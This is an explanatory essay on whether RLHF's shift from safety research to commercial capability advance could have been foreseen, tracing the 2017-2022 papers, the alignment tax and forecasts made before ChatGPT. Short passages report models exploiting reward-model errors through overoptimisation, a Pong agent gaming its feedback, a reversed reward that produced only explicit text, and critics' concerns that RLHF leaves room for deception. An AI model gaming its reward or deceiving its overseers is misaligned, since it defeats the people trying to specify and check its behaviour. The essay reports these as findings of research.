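# Could anyone have predicted which AI safety techniques would become capability advances?

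## What would it mean to predict that a safety technique will advance capabilities?

Human-feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare outputs in pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model trains on those predictions. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in 2017, partly for safety reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write down a good numerical goal. A machine that pursues a rough approximation of the goal can score well on the approximation while doing something its owner never wanted. The paper links this difficulty to a wider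 concern about AI systems whose objectives diverge from human values. Researchers call the work of getting AI systems to do what people want alignment.

In January 2022 OpenAI made models with this training the default in its interface for software developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called this training the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, citing OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

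A method that researchers built to make AI follow human wishes became part of how companies make chatbots. Whether anyone could have predicted this depends on what counts as a prediction and what counts as an advance. Both are easier to define if we know roughly what the training does to a model.

### How the training works

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns a lot about language and the world this way, but it only continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3,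 OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It returned three more story assignments, including one about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods. That is a reasonable continuation, since writing exercises on web pages often appear in lists, but it is useless as an answer.

The remedy Ouyang and colleagues tried in their InstructGPT models began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 further on these examples. This training works much as pretraining does, but uses demonstrations of the desired behaviour instead of text from the web.

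*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already given reasons not to stop at training by imitation. Such training treats an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym as the same kind of error, and it copies weak examples along with strong ones. It also needs somebody who can produce the right answer. People can often recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves, which was one reason Christiano and colleagues used comparisons.

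The contractors therefore also ranked the model's answers, four to nine per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons for each prompt. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score.

In the last step, the fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is practical because no person has to read these answers. Christiano and colleagues noted that systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a human to grade directly. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

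### The mathematics

Suppose the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. Its prediction of how often a person will choose A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters. Add 10 to every score and no prediction changes.

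Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For one comparison it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

with the natural logarithm, and training minimises the average over all comparisons.

Take scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that people will pick A about 82% of the time. If the person did pick A, the loss is about 0.20. If the person picked B, it is about 1.70. The correction grows with the surprise: the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.18 in one case and 0.82 in the other, so an unexpected choice pulls the two scores together about four and a half times as hard as an expected one pushes them apart. (People also make careless mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10%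 chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.82 here to about 0.79.)

With the reward model in hand, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the probability under the starting model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The left-hand term is the score. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since the scores mean little for other kinds of answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement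 Learning* (2026) still teaches the same objective and warns that a model which maximises the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

One can solve exactly for the model that maximises this expression. Its odds between any two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With the scores above and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^3$, about 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is $e^{15}$, more than three million. But an answer to which the starting model gave no probability still gets none. This isn't a hard limit in practice, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability and real training only approximates the optimum, but the objective still works by reweighting what the starting model could already produce.

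### New ability, easier use, commercial value

That last point matters because "capability advance" can mean at least three things.

It can mean predicting that the technique will give a system a new ability. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, although nobody knew how to write a formula that rewards a backflip. The skill was new to the robot, since training didn't start from a pretrained model whose existing abilities the feedback might have brought out.

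Advancing capabilities can also mean making the model's existing abilities easier to use, and most of what happened with InstructGPT looks like this. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" capabilities of GPT-3 that were hard to reach through prompting alone, since the training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and so had limited room to teach anything new. The paper's figures are consistent with this. Human-feedback training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also report a small contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts. The winning text noticeably improved GPT-3's ratings with no training, so a skilled user could have gotten part of the gain through prompting alone. Contractors still preferred the InstructGPT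 outputs.

Advancing capabilities can also mean increasing commercial value, which may change even when the model's abilities don't. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, compares image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and spread more widely. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. For InstructGPT, the commercial effect was positive, and he reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to models of similar size without its alignment training.

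The three can be hard to tell apart from test scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave human-feedback training on ordinary conversation to models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on computer code, and the models' programming scores rose. They guessed that the models had become better at following instructions in general, which would make the gain a case of easier use, even though it looks like a new ability.

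Whether a technique is an advance in any of these senses is also separate from whether it makes AI safer. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that human-feedback training has improved language models in various ways, but argue that it falls far short as a route to safety. Someone could consistently hold that it failed as safety research and succeeded as product development.

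### The alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for a partly opposite effect, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned compared with building one that isn't. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, counts money, developer time, computing power and lost performance as part of that cost.

Leike divides the alignment tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. He suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match its performance before alignment. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. For InstructGPT, he guesses, roughly by his own account, that development cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3 had, and he puts the delay at about nine months.

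The alignment tax can be negative. Bai and colleagues found that human-feedback training lowered the test scores of their small models, in some cases badly. Their two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better on questions posed without worked examples and no worse on questions posed with them. The researchers called this an alignment bonus. A few months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had reported a similar split for a much simpler technique, a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests and raised large models' scores. It slightly lowered scores at every size on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

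An alignment technique can still reduce performance on one measure (a positive tax) while improving it on another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly alignment was applied to one model. As the setting rose from 0.5 to 2.0, the model's score on the opening turn of a conversation rose from 8.14 to 8.51, while its score on the follow-up turn fell from 7.48 to 7.06.

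Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax because companies may not adopt a technique with a high one, and they presented their results as encouraging on that point. Less comfortably, the same reasoning implies that companies that are free to choose will mostly adopt safety techniques that cost little or pay for themselves, and a technique that pays for itself is already a capability advance in the commercial sense. Anyone who correctly forecast that a safety technique would be adopted voluntarily across the industry therefore had much of what they needed to forecast its capability effect (the amount by which safety work also speeds up capability advances), even if they didn't think of it in those terms.

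### Five things a forecaster could get right

A prediction can be anything from a vague hunch to a precise forecast. It helps to ask separately about the technique, the direction and size of its effect, the date, and whether the advance would have happened anyway.

Predicting which safety technique will advance capabilities is harder than it looks in retrospect. It is almost certain that some safety research will turn out to be useful for products, but knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between projects. To deserve credit, a forecast would have had to pick human-feedback training out of the other things safety researchers were working on at the time, much of which never came close to being used in a product.

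Predicting the direction means saying whether the technique will help or hurt capabilities, and by what measure. Because the results depended on model size, a careful researcher who had tested only small models in 2021 would have had good evidence for the wrong prediction. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that studying only small models could mislead researchers in this way.

The same advance can look huge or trivial depending on the unit used to measure it. Ouyang and colleagues judged that human-feedback training did more for helpfulness than making the model 100 times larger, which is an enormous effect by that measure. Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for having worked on the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In the comments, a critic estimated that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released two months before, was worth about $10 billion of extra investment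 in AI capabilities, and credited human-feedback training with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but was probably happy to agree once he learned that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. They still differed when they estimated the effect in time. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by something like one to four weeks, and the critic said eight to sixteen. These are two people's guesses, and neither claims much precision, but they show how far apart two forecasts can be even when both sides accept the same dollar figure.

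After the 2017 paper, OpenAI didn't deploy an early version of InstructGPT until January 2021, and InstructGPT became the default a year later. A forecaster who in 2018 expected commercial use within twelve months would have been right about the technique and the direction but years too early. Christiano admits to a similar miss with related safety methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a hard question into parts. He had expected interesting results from a mid-sized model in the GPT-3 family and says he was off by about two orders of magnitude in scale.

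The last part is counterfactual availability, meaning whether and how soon others would have developed the technique if safety researchers hadn't. If they would have done so within a few months, the safety work advanced capabilities by only those few months, however large the technique's effect on products. Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed it. His critic replied that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built such a training pipeline was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. This part is the hardest to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2017 paper.

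One forecast that can be scored this way is *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post by an outside researcher written soon after InstructGPT came out. It predicts that InstructGPT will be "a big deal" and says that people who care only about capabilities should take an interest, given what it achieved with about 100 times fewer parameters. The post is right about the technique and the direction of its effect, but it gives only a very rough idea of the size, gives no date, and doesn't address whether others would have reached the same result. It reads the published evidence well, but because the main result was already public, the prediction was much easier to make than it would have been in 2017.

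Rival AI companies that want to do safety research together need forecasts of this kind, because they must decide what the project will include before they know what it will produce, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on and share. If the joint work yields a method that improves every member's chatbot, the companies have pooled development on which they would otherwise have competed. If their lawyers exclude anything that might have commercial value, they will exclude the techniques with the lowest alignment tax, which are the ones most likely to be used. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists coordination among developers as one way to get them to accept a positive tax, but competition lawyers will want to examine any such agreement between rivals. For the lawyers, the direction and size of the expected effect indicate how much competition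 is at stake, and the expected date indicates whether the effect will fall within the life of the project. Counterfactual availability bears on whether the collaboration would change what reaches the market or only which company releases it first.

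## What did the human-feedback experiments of 2017 to 2022 show?

Before ChatGPT, the main evidence on whether human-feedback training would be commercially valuable came from six papers, which researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published between June 2017 and April 2022. That evidence is slight in the early papers and obvious by the end.

Training practice has changed since these experiments. As of 2025 and 2026, human-feedback training is one of several stages of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. It mainly shapes how a chatbot answers, including its tone and which requests it refuses. AI models supply many of the comparisons, and for mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on rewards based on results a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

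### Robots, Atari games and a language prototype that failed

Christiano and colleagues tested whether an AI system could learn a task without seeing its score. They chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a scoring formula. They hid the score from the system, blacking out that part of the screen in the games, and had people compare clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers could still see the score, so they could use it to check how well the system had learned.

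With 700 comparisons, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. Comparisons from real people were at worst about half as efficient as perfect ones generated by a computer. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them, but it never beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better than the standard algorithm on the racing game Enduro, where random exploration rarely leads to overtaking a car, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

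The networks were tiny by later standards. The reward model for the robot tasks had two layers of 64 units each.

According to a footnote in the paper, training on one Atari game took about a day of computing, which cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Human judgment had looked far too expensive to use as a training signal, but now it cost about as much as the computing. In June 2017 a careful reader could have concluded that companies would be able to afford to train AI on tasks where people can recognise good work but can't write down what makes it good, as in many paid jobs. The reader could only have guessed that this would work for text, because the experiments didn't involve language. Someone looking for a product would more likely have thought of robots.

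One failure in these experiments affected later work. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system trains.

Christiano also tried the method on language in mid-2017. With help from Alec Radford, who went on to lead the work on the first GPT models, he built a prototype using LSTMs, an older kind of neural network than the transformers used in GPT. Christiano later wrote that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, but he gave no numbers or reason. One plausible reason is that human-feedback training mostly changes how often a model produces things it could already write, and the language models of 2017 wrote badly. If so, the method needed better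 pretraining before it could do much for text.

The few people who knew about the prototype had a reason to expect less from the method. Christiano's account dates from 2023, so an outsider in 2017 could base a prediction only on the published successes with games and robots.

### Summaries, first badly and then well

By 2019 OpenAI had a much better language model to start from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

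The team began with style. The model read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for about a sentence, and people chose the happiest of four continuations or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear further gain. The team also trained a model on an automatic measure of positive sentiment derived from Amazon reviews, but people preferred the version trained on human choices 77% of the time.

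An accident showed how strong this kind of steering could be. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. The team had told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent.

Summarising was the harder test. The team collected 60,000 human choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles, then had people compare the resulting summaries with several alternatives.

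| People preferred the feedback-trained model to... | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| summaries written by humans | 96% | 84% |
| the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row weakens the results above it, because people preferred the output of a very simple program that prints the first three sentences of the source. The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copying helped accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they judged 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones accurate, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model.

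Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data. Contractors who wanted to work fast could quickly check whether a summary copied its source, so they seem to have rewarded copying. The researchers agreed with the contractors about the best of four samples only around 40% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves and 25% for random guessing. Because of the earlier results with Pong, the team had believed that collecting human choices continuously during training was crucial. This did give better results for summaries, but it also made the contractors' work hard to check, and nobody caught the copying in time.

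In September 2019, someone assessing the method's commercial value could have inferred that a few thousand human choices could change a model's tone, which is useful but modest. The summaries were evidence against the method as much as for it. The paper describes the work as important for capabilities as well as safety, and it singles out dialogue, where it is difficult to define a goal without the human participant. It therefore identified the right product three years before ChatGPT, but the experiments gave little reason yet to believe that product would succeed.

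A year later Stiennon and colleagues tried summaries again, with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They gave up continuous collection and sent comparisons to contractors in large batches, retraining the models between batches. They also trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Contractors now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. (These were choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 40%.)

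The results were much better. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. The human-written summaries came from the Reddit users who had written the posts, not from professionals. The model also summarized news articles, which it had never trained on, almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news.

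This is the first result in the series whose value can be roughly estimated in money. The cost of running a language model grows roughly in proportion to its size, so a company that gets better summaries from a model a tenth as large also saves most of the computing cost of every summary it sells. It pays for the training only once. For the larger model, that training took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, plus thousands of hours of contractors' time. A reader could also have seen that the saving might extend beyond summaries, since the paper describes the techniques as generic and lists dialogue, translation and question answering among the tasks where people can compare outputs.

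A sceptic could still reasonably argue that the gain might have come from careful human data in general, with reinforcement learning adding little, because the team hadn't been able to afford an equally expensive set of human-written summaries to train the supervised model on. Too much training against the reward model also made the summaries worse. As the reward model's scores rose, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the scores predicted the reverse of what people preferred.

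The result seems to have convinced people at OpenAI. Christiano, who led the team, later wrote that the method looked ready for production, and some of his colleagues began applying it to the company's products.

### From summaries to a general assistant

In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* went beyond the narrow task of summarizing and considered an assistant that could help with any request involving text, as ChatGPT would a year later. The Anthropic team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They studied the components of reinforcement learning from human feedback but did not do the reinforcement learning itself.

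The technique that took the least effort was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Two of the researchers wrote it without special care, and it was enough to make a large model behave like an assistant.

The team also compared models trained on preferences with models trained to imitate good examples. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing summaries, preference training was much better at picking out the better of two answers, and its lead tended to grow with model size. There was little difference on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. The team also found that a reward model needed fewer human comparisons if it was first trained on public data such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. At the largest sizes, this helped even with only 500 comparisons.

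These results gave mixed evidence about the value of human-feedback training. Reward models would improve as language models grew, and the data would get cheaper. But anyone who could write a prompt could get some of the assistant's usefulness without the training, which lowers the estimate of what the training itself contributed.

OpenAI made InstructGPT its default for developers in January 2022 and published the paper in March. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using about 40 contractors and rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training.

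Contractors preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 0.1% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3, and the human-feedback training took about 1.6%.

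This partly answers the sceptic of 2020. The largest InstructGPT model beat a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The comparison didn't hold labelling effort equal, though. The team had rankings for about two and a half times as many prompts as it had demonstrations for, but demonstrations take longer to write than rankings take to make, so it's hard to say which model the difference favours.

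Anyone following benchmark scores (results on standard public tests) could easily have missed all this. Answering questions and sorting text into categories, which such tests often measure, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of standard language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Human-feedback training by itself lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining, in which the model predicts web text. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much less well.

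Easier use also extended to harmful requests. When researchers asked for a toxic answer, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

In a paper published in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues stated the commercial value of alignment work almost outright. They wrote that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones.

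OpenAI's decision to make InstructGPT the default is also strong evidence, because the company's own product depended on it. It is weaker evidence for the reinforcement-learning step. The earlier InstructGPT models that customers had been trying learned from demonstrations alone, and Christiano describes a later model in the series, text-davinci-002, as the product of supervised tuning. Customers may have liked models that follow instructions, largely regardless of how OpenAI had trained them.

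In April 2022 Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's version of the full method, applied to a general assistant. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmless. Models trained to be both were much harder to provoke into harmful answers than models trained only to be helpful, and they were still very helpful. This was good news for a company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the public, since a model that is easily provoked is a liability. It also made Anthropic a second company with a working assistant built this way.

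### Small models as a guide to large ones

Could someone have found all this out earlier and more cheaply, by experimenting on small models? It depends on what they measured.

Bai and colleagues found that human-feedback training lowered test scores, an effect called an alignment tax, only in their smaller models. Anyone predicting the effect on larger models from those scores would have been misled. Truthfulness followed a similar pattern in InstructGPT. On a test built around common misconceptions, human-feedback training generally made the models more truthful than GPT-3, but the finished 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

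Small models were a better guide when judged by which outputs people preferred. The gain was clear at 1.3 billion parameters in both 2020 and 2022, and larger models did better still. But human comparisons are a good guide only when the people making them judge the right thing. People preferred the 2019 copying model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and anyone who trusted that figure would have been right about the technique for a bad reason.

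The discouraging results on language held up worse than the encouraging ones. Researchers improved on the 2017 prototype, the copied summaries and the small models' lower test scores once they had better models or better data. The encouraging finding that a modest amount of human feedback can train a system to do what people want held up from the Atari games to InstructGPT. I would be wary of concluding that early failures mean little, since this is only one technique and everybody already knows it succeeded.

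### When the signal became strong

The answer differs for insiders and outsiders, and by how much one wanted to predict.

By September 2020 there was strong evidence for the narrow claim that human feedback can make a language model much better at a useful task. Feedback made up for a tenfold difference in model size, an effect too large to explain by the length of the summaries or the low quality of the human-written ones. Readers of that paper still had to guess whether the method would work on the mix of requests customers make. OpenAI's staff could start to find out during 2021, because they had the customers' prompts. Outsiders found out between January and March 2022, first when OpenAI made the feedback-trained models its default and then when it published the results behind that change.

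I don't think the prediction was already justified in 2017 or 2019. To be confident then, a person would have had to believe that the copying was a fault in the data and that results from Atari would carry over to language. Both beliefs turned out to be largely correct, but the published experiments gave little support for either.

Even in April 2022, the evidence was almost entirely about quality and cost. The raters were paid contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time and hadn't written the prompts they were judging. None of the six papers measured how much customers would pay for the improvement, or how many people who had never used a language model would start using one that answered their questions. A forecaster could estimate the savings from getting the same quality from a model a hundredth of the size, but needed other evidence to estimate demand for a chatbot.

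It was also unclear how much of the gain a company could get without reinforcement learning. A good prompt produced part of it and supervised fine-tuning produced more, with less than a tenth of the compute the full method used. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting whether AI products would improve, but it matters a great deal for deciding how much of the improvement to credit to human-feedback training. No published experiment compared the alternatives on equal budgets.

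## What did researchers expect before ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Much of the writing about what researchers expected before then came later, from people who already knew the outcome. Documents from before the release are better evidence, although announcements and research plans show only what researchers were willing to say in public, which may differ from what they privately expected.

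### Too expensive to be practical

The earliest doubts were about cost. In his January 2023 essay, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgments were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. He was writing years later, but he had raised the same concern in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital, a website active in the mid-2010s.

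The essay considers a system that learns to answer questions. Developers would normally collect a large set of labelled examples once and reuse it for every new algorithm. But if people have to judge the system's own answers, they must keep judging throughout training, because the answers change as the system learns. Christiano concluded that the expense of this judging limits which techniques researchers can pursue, and that it probably restricts work on controlling AI especially severely.

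In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues claimed that their method was practical for state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning systems, since people had to give feedback on only about 0.1% of what the system did. Three of the paper's DeepMind co-authors were more guarded in their public announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). They wrote that a person might still have to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number had to come down before the method would suit real-world problems. The two statements are compatible, because a state-of-the-art system in 2017 could be one that played Atari games, but the second implies that the method was not yet ready for products.

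The announcement also suggested letting people give feedback in ordinary language, and predicted that this would be a step-change. The idea was to use language to teach a system, not to train a system to write, although in hindsight it sounds like a chatbot.

By his later account, Christiano was more optimistic in private. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. He hoped to have a prototype of iterated amplification around the end of that year. In this proposed safety method, AI systems help people do tasks they couldn't do alone. He says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. They were for finishing the research, and he mentions no estimate of when anyone would sell the result.

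### Safety in the headline, efficiency in a footnote

In public, both companies presented the 2017 work as safety research. The first sentence of OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls it a step towards building safe AI systems, and the page later invites readers who want to work on such problems to join the safety team. Neither announcement mentions a product. The press presented the work the same way. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) introduced the algorithm as an attempt to make AI safer.

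A footnote to OpenAI's announcement gives more evidence of commercial value, because it suggests that human feedback could save skilled engineers' time. The team had spent two hours writing a formula by hand to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The formula worked, but the backflip was less elegant than that of the robot trained on human feedback. The team thought there would be many cases where feedback could specify a goal faster and more intuitively than a hand-written formula.

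So a close reader in 2017 could have learned the right direction from the people who did the work, but would have found no hint of the size or date. The two companies were rivals, but they said they planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. A lawyer checking that collaboration would have seen its safety purpose at once and could easily have missed the footnote.

### Usefulness as a requirement

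Some alignment researchers intended their techniques to be useful from the start. In January 2017, several months before the Atari results, Christiano explained why in the slides *Scalable AI control*. He wanted every working AI system to have an aligned version that was nearly as efficient and stayed so as the underlying technology improved. Without one, developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

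The following year Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, built a research programme around this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Its core was the 2017 method, which they called reward modeling, and they wanted to extend it to tasks that people can't easily judge.

Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person would have to read the whole book to give a single judgment, which makes feedback slow and expensive. Other agents could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the helpers by reward modeling too, and then use them to train the novel-writing agent. Repeating the process would help people make harder and harder judgments. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward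 modeling, and they listed as an open question whether the helpers' mistakes would add up.

One of their requirements was that alignment be "economical". Training an aligned agent shouldn't cost more, or give worse performance, than training any other kind, because otherwise people would have a reason to build unaligned ones. By itself, this requires only that the alignment tax be zero, and a technique with no tax could spread through the whole industry without speeding up capability advances.

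Four years before ChatGPT, Leike and colleagues came close to predicting that a safety technique would remove an obstacle to commercial use. They wanted machine learning to help with answering emails, software engineering and running a business, which have no ready-made score. They thought that essentially every economically valuable task a person can do on a computer could be framed as a reinforcement-learning problem, and that the lack of reward functions was one of the things holding the technology back. In closing, they wrote that alignment research could be key to "getting ahead of future bottlenecks" in deploying machine learning. They hedged this claim with "could", and warned elsewhere that their programme might fail.

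"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also came close to describing the route that later worked. It listed the amount of feedback as its first challenge, but suggested this might be manageable if an agent had already learned to do a broad range of real-world tasks. Such an agent might have picked up concepts closely related to what people want, and the rest would then take much less effort to explain. The paper also suggested learning from existing video and prose, either through unsupervised pretraining or by paying people to annotate it. It estimated that annotating about 500,000 hours of film would cost roughly $50 million, assuming ten hours of labour per hour of film at $10 an hour. Pretraining turned out to be the better choice, and InstructGPT then needed fairly little human feedback.

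A reader in 2018 would have had trouble picking out pretraining from the paper. It discusses ten approaches without ranking them, and pretraining appears under one of these, in a short paragraph that also covers annotating films. Most of the paper is about agents that act in an environment such as a game, and it recommends starting with experiments on such agents.

Leike and colleagues did not estimate the size of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they thought imitation learning was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term, partly because even a perfect imitator is only as good as the people it copies. If that is right, the reinforcement-learning step should eventually add a lot. Christiano wrote in January 2023 that imitation then worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. Both views could be true, since one is about the long run, but someone who consulted both men before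 ChatGPT might have got quite different ideas of how much reinforcement learning would add.

As the results improved, researchers said more openly that their techniques made models more useful. By March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, had published results showing that it was more useful and roughly by how much.

### Warnings before the release

People outside these teams were also arguing about side effects before ChatGPT. In a mid-2022 forum discussion, someone asked why safety-minded people worked on human-feedback training. The questioner cited critics who said it taught models brittle preferences, left room for deception and so brought more dangerous capabilities closer.

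In reply, a safety researcher agreed that human feedback alone would probably end badly, but argued that it was still better than training AI purely on automatic rewards, such as winning games. Moving the culture of the AI companies towards human feedback had seemed good to the researcher, so adoption by the companies was one of the aims. More ambitious safety methods also build on human feedback and needed a realistic baseline for comparison. The researcher also thought that by 2022 safety people shouldn't spend much more time refining the basic method.

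In another exchange, probably from the same year, a commenter argued more bluntly that big AI companies would use human feedback by default because they needed it to deploy their products, so safety researchers should work on the problems it wouldn't solve. The commenter hadn't thought about it much and was mostly deferring to others. Someone replied that it was a sign of progress that people now found this obvious, since writing human values into a reward function had seemed hopeless a decade earlier. If Christiano's memory of the years before 2017 is accurate, people who followed the subject had gone from considering human feedback impractical to taking it for granted that companies would use it in about five years. OpenAI's decision to make InstructGPT its default presumably contributed to that change.

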